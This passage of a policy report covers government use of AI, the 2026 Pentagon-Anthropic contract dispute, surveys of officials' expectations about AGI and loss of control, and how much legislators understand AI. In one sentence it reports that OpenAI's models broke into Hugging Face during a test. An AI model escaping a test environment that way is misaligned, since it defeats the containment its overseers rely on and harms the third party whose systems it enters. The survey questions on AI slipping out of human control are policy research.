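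Even if the 26-minute saving is accurate, it may not increase output. Suppose a caseworker drafts a refusal letter in ten minutes instead of twenty, but the letter then waits nine days for a manager's signature. The applicant gets it no sooner. If the draft cites an invented regulation, the manager loses the time the caseworker saved, and a survey of Copilot users won't record that loss unless the manager also uses Copilot. The caseworker may also use the spare minutes to write a longer letter or go home on time, which is a benefit but doesn't increase output.

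A better trial would assign licences at random, count the cases each group finished, and have someone who doesn't know which group handled a case check its quality. Some governments publish figures that come closer to this than the British surveys did. Korea reports that an AI system cut the time needed to prepare procurement documents by 70 per cent, though preparing documents is only one step in a purchase. Brazil's Alice, which scans public contracts for signs of fraud and error, helped cut the time needed to process an audit from 400 days to eight. An audit is a finished product, and the gain is so large that a flawed comparison probably couldn't explain all of it, but the figure doesn't show whether the audits recovered more money.

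### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments buy most of this AI from companies. Contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the American federal use cases that are in full operation and whose origin is known. A government and its supplier can disagree about how the government may use the product, as the Pentagon and Anthropic did in 2026.

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic made special versions for them, passed an 18-month vetting for top-secret work, and in July 2025 won an agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms had always forbidden the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but it had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see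 what the Pentagon did with the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the military. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The Pentagon got six months to comply because, PBS reported, the technology was already embedded in military platforms. Within days, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

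The Pentagon had a serious argument. An elected government decides how its armed forces fight, and a general who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that its maker can't object halfway through. Hegseth said that other suppliers would never hold a veto. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another company.

It gave different reasons for the two restrictions. On autonomous weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for decisions where a mistake could kill people, an objection that should weaken as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible a kind of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. That concern grows as models improve. An "all lawful uses" clause settles both points in the same way for the life of the contract, even if the models or the law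 change.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The judge noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security days before declaring it a danger, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating with it afterwards. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, but not that it could bar every defence contractor from doing any business with Anthropic.

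On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority considered it the secretary's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology. The two rulings can both stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws. The larger difference is in how closely the judges were willing to examine a claim of national security. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will. The case was still open in November.

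Meanwhile, the Treasury and other agencies sought access to Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* reported that the treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff met the company's chief executive while the lawsuits were under way. One official told Axios that "every agency except" the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic.

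The difficulty of leaving a supplier depended on how deeply its product was built into an agency's work. The State Department switched the model behind its internal chatbot, StateChat, within about a week, but it moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Defense One's *StateChat users move to older AI model as State dumps Anthropic* (2026) notes that the new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months before the old one's, so it lacked more than a year of recent world events.

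The Pentagon's remedy is to use several suppliers. GenAI.mil began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August. An official told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, that the department wants to avoid being locked in to one company. This is sensible, and would limit the disruption if one supplier withdrew or fell out with the government. It helps less with work that only the best model can do, which is presumably why agencies kept asking for Mythos.

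### What daily use teaches

Officials who use AI every day learn things that no briefing conveys well, such as how fluent a wrong answer can be. They may also learn how fast AI is improving, depending on the tool and the task.

Official tools tend to arrive late. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the military version of ChatGPT on 9 February, but it opened nearly seven months later, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow between three- and fourfold in that time. The comparison is rough, since a company can put a newer model into a product during testing, and it is reasonable to test software before soldiers use it. StateChat is the clearer case, because GPT-4.1 had been on the market for almost a year when the State Department adopted it. A diplomat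 who judged AI by StateChat in March 2026 would have concluded that AI was getting worse.

A shortage of computing capacity may widen the gap. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in September that the department did not have enough capacity and should match the size of its models to the job. This is sensible, because routine tasks such as filling in a travel form don't require a frontier model, but it also means that more staff will spend their days using models well short of the best.

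The tasks officials use AI for also make its progress harder to see. Among the 36 countries in the OECD survey, the most common use of generative AI is to help public servants with drafting, searching and similar tasks. Models have summarised memos tolerably for years, and a model that can also prove a theorem will summarise them only slightly better. An official who sees that small improvement may reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that AI in general is improving slowly. People who write software for the government, or look for security flaws in it, are better placed to notice progress because their work includes problems that last year's models could not solve.

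Some officials do use the most advanced AI at home. The OECD points out that public servants often have personal accounts with commercial chatbots and use them for work, with or without permission. An analyst with a private subscription may therefore know more about current AI than one would guess from the department's official tools, but this knowledge is hard to share if the analyst was not supposed to be using the chatbot.

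American agencies start planning a budget a year and a half before the fiscal year begins, so its assumptions are two and a half years old by the time that year ends. Brookings warns that an AI pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches full scale.

Agencies could learn more from their existing use of AI at little cost. A benefits office could keep fifty real cases that its current model gets wrong, remove the names, and test each new model on them. After three or four rounds, its managers would have a record of how quickly the failures were declining in their own work and which kinds persisted.

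## What do officials believe about the future of AI?

The most direct evidence of what officials expect from AI comes from American national security. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 people more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*, a study for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Of these people, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior staff of the National Security Council. The rest were academics, technologists and other specialists.

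The researchers defined "AGI-like" systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Each respondent gave the dates by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such systems arriving. Sixty-three per cent of respondents put the 50 per cent date at 2032 or sooner, and 80 per cent put it at 2035 or sooner.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032 |
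| When will superintelligence follow? | Median 2038; twenty people said never |
| Will reliable warning signs come before AGI? | 39% confident, 39% sceptical, 5% very confident |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said 10% or more |
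| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said less than 1% |

These answers come closer to forecasts than anything in the national AI plans, because they attach odds to dates. But IST keeps them confidential, so nobody will be able to check in 2032 whether a particular official was right. People may also disagree then about whether AGI has arrived, since "all domains" may or may not include physical work such as repairing a boiler.

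The figure for losing control is harder to interpret. The answers clustered at the two ends of the scale, which suggests that respondents had different events in mind. An AI agent that breaks out of a test for an afternoon and one that has taken over a country are both outside human control. Six days after the survey closed, OpenAI disclosed an incident of the smaller kind, in which its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anyone who had that sort of event in mind should have answered close to 100 per cent. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. That overstates the result, because the median answer was 33 per cent.

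IST also stresses that 61 per cent put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61 per cent is about 34 people, less than a third of everyone surveyed. About nine of them chose the same range for both answers and may have thought the risk just tolerable. Of those asked about acceptable risk, 24 per cent said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

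### Whom the survey represents

IST used a convenience sample, recruiting respondents through professional networks and asking them to suggest others instead of drawing names at random from a list of officials. It invited 350 people, offering each $150 for a questionnaire that took 30 to 50 minutes, and just under a third answered. An official who thinks AI is a fad is less likely to spend that long answering questions about it than one who worries about it every day, and a larger sample recruited the same way would have the same bias. More than 93 per cent of the respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some form.

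The survey was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. IST says its funders do not determine its conclusions, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in such surveys, also had input into the questionnaire. There is no sign that anyone adjusted the results, but a funder can influence a survey through the choice of topics, and this one asked at length about catastrophe and loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably contains too many people who care about those subjects.

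The respondents' written comments also suggest that they are unusual among their colleagues. When asked what the American national security community most misunderstands about AI, they most often said its speed. One wrote that the community "does not yet feel the AGI", and another that "we are fighting the war of 2023 still". If these respondents are right, a random sample of the community would have given later dates for AGI. Others said that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. A few rejected AGI as a guide to policy and suspected companies of defining it to attract investment.

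The survey is still valuable because people in these jobs rarely answer such questions. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the report, said at its launch that her institute had found the group very difficult to reach. The results are good evidence that a sizeable number of experienced American officials expect AGI within a decade. They don't show what share of officials expect this, and they don't cover other countries, since everyone surveyed was based in the United States.

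IST's median of 2032 does not show that officials expect advanced AI sooner than scientists do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, fifteen years later. But the researchers answered three years before IST's respondents, before much of the recent progress, and they answered a different question. The same review warns that experts' dates change substantially with the wording. IST's median also looks rather late compared with the forecast of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues.

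### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An older study avoided IST's sampling problem but covered less about where AI is heading. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) used random samples of elected officials from American counties, towns and townships with more than 1,000 residents. The researchers received 524 complete responses in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and 504 from a separate sample a year later. They did not choose officials for an interest in AI, though those who took part may still differ from those who didn't.

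Asked about AI's effects between 2025 and 2050, 83 per cent of officials across both years of the survey expected more surveillance, 69 per cent more misinformation and 62 per cent more innovation. In their own communities, 48 per cent expected fewer jobs and 17 per cent expected more. About a fifth to a quarter answered "I don't know" to several questions, including those on inequality and the national economy, which may be the most reasonable answer a local official can give about effects as distant as 2050.

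After ChatGPT's release, these officials' policy preferences changed more clearly than their predictions. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 per cent. Yet Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in officials' predictions about specific effects of AI. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent, but the researchers were also using that question for an experiment. Because each survey wave had different respondents, the study can't show whether any individual changed their mind.

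None of the main questions covered how capable AI would become, or when. An official who expected fewer jobs by 2050 might have been thinking of AGI in 2035, or of slightly better accounting software spread over 25 years. The closest question to a short-term forecast was whether officials' own local government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, which 57 per cent thought unlikely. Just over half said they would not feel adequately informed to make such decisions. Officials gave these answers in 2022 and 2023, and their views may have changed considerably since.

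### What members of Congress say

National legislators leave a record of public statements, which AI has made cheap to search. In January 2026, *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on an online forum, analyzed every sitting member of Congress at a cost of a few hundred dollars. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for what each member had said about AI. GPT-4o then scored the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

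Roughly 20 members of Congress, about 4 per cent, appeared to take AGI seriously. For 151 members, more than a quarter, Claude found no substantial quotations about AI. The author saw no obvious link between members' political ideology and whether they took AGI seriously. The author checked many of the quotations against their sources and found few errors, but described the scores as noisy.

The 96 per cent of Congress not on the list may include members who expect AGI. Some, such as a member of the agriculture committee, may have had no occasion to say so, and others may have said so in a local interview that the search missed. The list also depends on which statements its author chose to count. It omits Representative Dusty Johnson, who said six months earlier, at a June 2025 hearing on AI held by a House committee on China, that "anybody who doesn't feel urgency around this issue is not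 paying attention". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* described that hearing as a sign that lawmakers were starting to take AGI seriously.

Positive statements are not much more reliable as evidence. At the same hearing Representative Jill Tokuda described superintelligence as one of the largest existential threats we face, but was restating a witness's testimony before asking a question. Tokuda is on the list, with a note that the evidence is very limited. Politicians also speak to please voters, donors or the committee chair, and their staff write many of their words. One reader of the analysis, who had recently started working in politics, advised comparing what members say with how they vote, because a member can express concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

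Members' actions can also contradict labels based on their statements. The analysis classed Senator Elissa Slotkin as someone who takes AGI seriously but worries mainly about losing a race to China. Two months later, she introduced a bill to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI in lethal force, surveillance of Americans and nuclear weapons. A person can want both to beat China and to limit military AI, and a score based on past quotations can easily miss one of these aims. The list is most useful as a guide to who has spoken publicly about AGI, and it shows that few members had done so by the start of 2026.

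### What British ministers say

On 3 February 2026, Baroness Berger asked in the British House of Lords when ministers expected superintelligence and how it would affect the country. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, Lord Leong replied for the government that "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security. Berger overstated his reply when she thanked him for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge over the course of the next couple of years".

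A few minutes later Lord Ranger told the House that most experts expected artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". Nobody asked either man which experts he meant. Leong did not object to the later dates, and answered the rest of Ranger's question, about small firms and government contracts. Within about a quarter of an hour, the House had heard forecasts that AI would surpass people in two years, in four, and in fifteen to twenty, if it ever did.

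Two members pressed for firmer answers. Lord Tarassenko pointed out that an international scientific report published that day had found AI improving faster than anticipated, and asked for a commission of experts to study the consequences. Leong answered that the AI Security Institute had run more than 30 tests of advanced models in the previous couple of months. When Lord Markham asked whether the government was preparing its own forecast, Leong described its spending on AI. Leong did not say in either answer what AI would be able to do.

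Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, was more careful in a written answer to Parliament in January. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that there was considerable uncertainty about AGI but that its possibility "must be taken seriously", and that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress. This is a sound position, and it shows that someone in the department had thought about the matter, but he gave no odds. A minister who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 5 per cent could have given the same answer as one who put it at 60 per cent, although the two should probably be preparing differently.

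Civil servants draft most ministerial answers, and ministers have good reasons not to give a date for superintelligence. If the government said it expected superintelligence by 2030, people would immediately ask what it was doing about their jobs. These answers are therefore better evidence of what the government is willing to say than of what Leong or Narayan privately believes. British leaders had also heard about superintelligence years before 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that the idea was gaining ground in high-level policy debate, and cited remarks Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made after meeting the heads of AI companies.

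### What Chinese officials say

The evidence on Chinese officials is mainly speeches and plans, which the Communist Party prepares with great care. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with one of his fullest public statements on AI. Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", said AI was advancing at "a staggering speed", and called for constant work to "forestall loss of control". He compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He did not mention AGI or say when AI would gain any particular capability.

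Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, called Xi's phrase about losing control his first known reference to that risk for AI specifically. But she did not think it showed that China's leaders shared the worries of Western safety researchers, who fear that a very capable AI might pursue aims its makers never intended. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable", which may mean that the party controls it, that hackers can't take it over, or that it runs on Chinese technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group suggested that the tone changed because Chinese models are now close to the frontier, which gives leaders in Beijing more reason to discuss the safety of the most advanced models. When Chinese models lagged behind, they treated it as a distant problem.

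Other Chinese officials had used similar language earlier. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects examples, including a 2023 speech in which the ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, warned of AI becoming "a runaway wild horse" and wanted people to be able to press a stop button. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that everyone ignores. MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI and chose quotations that suggest China would agree to such limits. The quotations are genuine, but the officials were speaking to foreign audiences, and China has an interest in appearing responsible to them.

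Whether Beijing expects AGI is disputed, partly because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or simply general-purpose AI, as opposed to a program that does one job. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, argues that officials usually mean the latter. He points out that the 2017 national AI plan used the term only once, in passing, and that the 2025 AI Plus guideline did not refer to AGI directly. When the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, used the term in 2023, the party's newspaper defined it as AI that can handle many kinds of task. This definition is less clear than Chan suggests, since the newspaper also called this kind of AI "strong AI" and said it could reason from one case to another as a person does.

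China's five-year plan of March 2026 does not make clear what officials believe about AGI. According to the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, the plan calls for exploring paths towards *tongyong rengong zhineng* ("general-purpose artificial intelligence") in less than half a sentence of a 140-page document. One participant took the brevity as a sign that the officials who wrote the plan had not understood the importance of AGI. Another thought they were not writing about AGI.

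Contrary to Chan, the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that since mid-2025 Beijing has tied the most advanced models to its plans for modernising industry and to long-term milestones. But the AI Plus targets concern adoption, so they reveal little about how capable officials expect AI to be. State funding offers better support for the Jamestown view. Hannas, Chang and Chou, of CSET, found that China's top state-funded institutes are looking for their own routes to AGI, by giving AI a body and letting it learn from its surroundings.

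Chan also looked at what Beijing does. A government rushing to build AGI would presumably import as many advanced American chips as it could, centralize the country's computing power, and stop its companies from giving away their best models. In February 2026 Beijing was doing none of these things, though by July the media reported that China might restrict access to some of its open models. This is fairly good evidence that the Chinese state was not rushing to build AGI at the start of the year. It is weaker evidence that Chinese leaders don't expect AGI, because they may think it is coming and that China can catch up quickly if America gets there first. Chan found that view among Chinese AI scientists.

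The heads of China's AI companies speak much more openly about AGI. The founder of DeepSeek has said that "our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive calls its arrival a certainty and expects superintelligence to follow. Xi and Premier Li Qiang have met some of these executives, so Chinese leaders have heard the case for AGI, and their silence about it is more likely deliberate than due to ignorance.

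### Expecting AGI does not settle the policy

American officials who expect AGI disagree about what to do about it. *What Washington Says About AGI* names 21 members of Congress who take it seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Seven of them, including six Republicans, talk about it mainly or only as a race with China. The other 14 also express some concern about safety, though the author is unsure about one of them. On these small numbers, a member's party doesn't predict whether they take AGI seriously, but it is a fairly good predictor of what they want to do about it.

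The IST respondents were also divided. Asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 29 per cent favoured speed, 32 per cent safety and 38 per cent a balance. The gap between the two camps is only three or four people, though IST describes it as a tilt towards caution. Respondents were more cautious on more specific questions. Sixty-one per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on weapons that use AI, while 10 per cent were opposed. Only 10 per cent would give priority to developing AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, which is roughly what the leading companies are trying to build.

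Two officials who both expect AGI in 2032 can still disagree about whether to race toward it or slow down, because each position also depends on other beliefs. The case for racing requires that China will build AGI if America doesn't, that the first country to build it will keep the advantage, and that the winner will be able to control it. Chan reports that key officials in the Biden administration accepted something like this argument, and reasoned about AGI as an earlier generation had reasoned about the atomic bomb. The case for slowing down depends on control being the hardest part, so that an AGI built in California could be as dangerous to Americans as one built in Shanghai. It also requires a way to get China to slow down too.

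The Pentagon knows that imperfectly aligned AI is dangerous but judges delay to be worse. Its AI strategy of January 2026 says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making an AI do what its makers intend. Representative Nancy Mace put the same view more bluntly, saying that if America falls behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison".

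This judgment depends heavily on what China is doing, so the dispute over a Chinese phrase matters in Washington. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the story of a race between the two countries powerful but misleading. If that is right, American officials have more time to be careful than many of them think. But they can't be sure, and China could change course. An official who expects AGI soon and can't tell what Beijing intends may reasonably want both to stay ahead and seek an agreement.

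Some officials want both. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi told the June 2025 hearing that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released "until we know it's safe", and was working on a bill to require AGI to follow human values and obey the law. That same week he helped introduce another bill to keep Chinese models out of the federal government. Doubts about AGI don't determine which policy someone supports, either. One IST respondent argued that the United States could keep improving its military AI without deciding whether AGI was likely, while others who distrusted the hype wanted the government to test every system before relying on it.

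## How well do lawmakers know the technology they govern?

Legislators have to vote on AI whether or not they have a view of its future. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft law on frontier models that runs to nearly 270 pages. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year. There is little evidence on how well legislators understand AI. Most of it concerns whether they use AI, which is easier to ask about than what they understand.

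### How many lawmakers use AI

In September 2026 more than two dozen members of Congress and governors told Axios that they had never used AI or rarely used it. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) names several who hold senior posts. Roger Wicker chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Pentagon, where half a million people use AI nearly every day. Asked about his own use, he answered "Heavens no". James Risch, who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, doesn't use it either. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee that allocates federal spending, said she needed a "primer on AI". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used it.

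Two dozen politicians who talked to reporters are not a representative sample of Congress, and the same reporters also found enthusiasts. Senator John Hickenlooper, who is 74, uses AI "for everything". Representative Don Beyer, 76, went back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. NOTUS's *Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI* found more than a dozen Democratic senators experimenting with chatbots. Angus King, an independent allied with the Democrats, used his phone during a hearing to ask Claude about wind and solar capacity before he questioned the energy secretary. King is 82, so age isn't a reliable guide to how well members know AI, though NOTUS found that younger members tend to know more.

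A much larger survey suggests that AI use is common in Washington. Penta Group, a consultancy, questioned 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and the agencies. Six in ten said they used AI at least once a day. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27 per cent said it informed their views on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. That put AI level with experts and web searches. Thirteen per cent of Democrats avoided AI entirely in their daily work, compared with 5 per cent of Republicans.

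Even if all 535 voting members of Congress had answered Penta's survey, they would make up only about a quarter of its sample. The survey is therefore mainly evidence about staff and appointees, and it is compatible with what Otterbein and colleagues heard. Representative Cleo Fields, for example, does not use AI, but his press secretary told The Washington Post that Claude saves her three or four hours a week (*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, 2026).

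Staff experience with AI also varies widely. Aubrey Wilson, who trains congressional offices to use AI, told Tews for *Can Congress Use AI?* (2026) that many staffers had still never written a prompt and that some members had banned the technology from their offices. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in the summer of 2025 and let offices sign up from January. By August about half were in use, according to The Washington Post.

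Only one poll asked national legislators directly whether they understood AI. In May 2023 YouGov questioned 108 British MPs, chosen to represent the House of Commons, for Appraise, a network of communications specialists. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44 per cent felt optimistic about AI, but only 23 per cent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. That is about 25 MPs, and the true figure could easily have been seven points higher or lower because the sample was so small. The 2024 general election has since replaced about half of the House.

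No comparable poll of a national legislature seems to have followed. The nearest thing is an informal vote at a conference on AI and parliaments in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025, where, as IPU's *From vision to action* (2026) reports, nobody claimed to be at an advanced stage. But the question was about how parliaments use AI in their own work. (The IPU is the world association of parliaments.)

Even a new version of the YouGov poll would measure confidence more than knowledge. An MP who has read one newspaper article may feel better informed than one who has read fifty. A better poll would include questions with known answers, such as whether a current model can complete a day-long programming task, or whether its developers can reliably explain why it gave a particular reply.

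### Does a lawmaker need to use AI to regulate it?

One House Democrat told Otterbein and colleagues that anyone overseeing AI has to use it regularly. Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the industry's harshest critics, told NOTUS that people can't understand what they are talking about unless they get a sense of the technology. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, disagrees. He has never knowingly used AI, and said through a spokesperson that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the government should regulate it. Senator Tim Kaine said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgment more than a machine's.

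Pallone's comparison works well for deciding whether to regulate. A legislator can learn from constituents about a cloned voice that tricked a pensioner, or a data centre that raised electricity bills, without ever opening a chatbot. The comparison works less well for deciding how to regulate, because expert advice about AI goes out of date quickly. Legislators who write drug laws rely on chemists and doctors, who have studied heroin for more than a century. Heroin has not changed in that time, while AI models change every few months.

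Kaine and three other senators have first-hand impressions of AI, but from old or built-in products that are much weaker than a frontier model. Kaine said the only AI he was familiar with was a tool that tries to summarise email chains and often gets them wrong. Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Susan Collins mentioned AI text that appears unasked in a web search or on a phone. Senator Jeff Merkley told NOTUS about exchanging a few sentences, years ago, with a voice assistant that may have been Alexa.

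An hour with a good model would correct such impressions, especially on a task the legislator already knows well. Senator Brian Schatz used AI to analyse the grant requests he reviews for the Appropriations Committee, where he can recognise a mistake, and concluded that AI is wrong more often than people are. Learning about an unfamiliar subject from a chatbot is riskier, because the user can't tell when the answers are wrong. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives across Alabama. He told The Washington Post that it was like talking to an expert, but that it may not be completely right.

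How much personal use helps also depends on the bill. The proposed GUARD Act would require chatbot companies to verify their users' ages. A member who has used a chatbot will have some idea of what a teenager might ask it, and of how irritating repeated identity checks would be. The draft law on frontier models raises questions that ordinary use can't answer. Nobody can find out by chatting whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, because public models are trained to refuse such requests and only a biologist could judge the reply. Using a chatbot also doesn't reveal how securely its maker guards it against theft, or how many jobs it will replace. Legislators depend on specialists for such questions, as they do with medicines and aircraft.

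### The office that Congress closed

Congress once had its own technology specialists. A 1972 act created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give early indications of a technology's probable benefits and harms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

OTA began a study when the head of a committee asked for one. A board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, supervised the office and approved its work. Its staff of about 200 drew on outside consultants and workshops, and other experts reviewed each assessment. Some requests needed only a quick answer, while others led to studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The committee received the full report, and every member of Congress could read a summary.

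OTA's assessments set out several policy options and left the choice to Congress. This presumably helped the office work for both parties, since recommending one option would have set it against everyone who preferred another. Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* counts nearly 750 OTA publications in 23 years, including shorter background papers and case studies. They covered defence, energy, health care, space and much else.

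Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, and the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, closed OTA the following year in a drive for smaller government. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, calls the office a resounding success and its closure a victory for ignorance and deference to industry. Many conservatives disagreed. R Street Institute's *The Office of Technology Assessment* lists the usual objections to bringing it back, among them that its work was ideologically biased, that it would encourage more government intervention, and that it would add another expert bureaucracy. R Street, a free-market think tank, still proposed reviving the office in 2018.

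Closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) saved $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who co-wrote R Street's proposal, thinks an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Congress could revive the office without a new law, because it stopped funding OTA but never repealed the act that created it. LegBranch's *New CRS report offers an authoritative review of the current debate* says the Congressional Research Service has given Congress five options, the first of which is to revive OTA under that act.

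### Who advises Congress now

Congress gave part of OTA's job to its audit office, GAO. In the Congressional Research Service's report, Sargent (2020) counts 16 technology assessments by GAO between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO created a science and technology team with 49 analysts and plans for 140. The team now has more than 100 staff, but they don't all do OTA's kind of work. GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics* shows that the team also oversees federal research programmes, writes guides for managing complex projects and helps auditors with data. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing".

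The team is also growing while GAO as a whole shrinks. For 2027, GAO requested funding for 3,210 staff, about a tenth fewer than in late 2024, though it kept emerging science and technology among its five priorities. Noveck, in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, described steeper long-term declines to a House subcommittee: committee staffs were about 40 per cent smaller than in 1980, and expertise at Congress's three main support agencies had shrunk by 45 per cent since the mid-1970s.

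Congress has considered filling the gap. In 2018 it commissioned a study from the National Academy of Public Administration, which advised strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and appointing a science and technology adviser for Congress. The academy did not evaluate a revival of OTA, because Congress had already spent years building up GAO's capacity. According to the American Institute of Physics, people the academy interviewed asked for something much simpler, a standing list of experts whom committees could call for advice or invite to hearings.

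Some lawmakers and their staff now turn to chatbots for help. A Republican aide told The Washington Post that a subcommittee had used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, has no full-time staff and uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing bills. This may well be better than having no help. But many AI bills would regulate the companies that make the chatbots, and a legislator with no other adviser is unlikely to notice if an answer leaves out a serious option.

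Fellowships supply some expertise. TechCongress puts technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a conservative-leaning think tank, trains staff who already work there. Samuel Hammond, its director of AI policy, told Transformer that staffers come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. A fellow can turn that vague request into a bill, or explain why a proposed bill won't work. But fellows are temporary, and critics complain that the programmes often have links to the technology industry. Kosar thinks the programmes do good on the whole, but asks why Congress relies on outside groups to supply people it could hire itself.

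Congressional staff can also take short courses, such as the three-day one Stanford University held in August 2026. Most sessions lasted about an hour, on subjects such as data, chips, health care and national security. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists mostly academics as speakers, but Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke at a dinner on American industry, and John Hennessy, who chairs Google's parent company, was one of the closing speakers. No session was devoted to forecasting how capable AI will become, though the final talk covered new developments.

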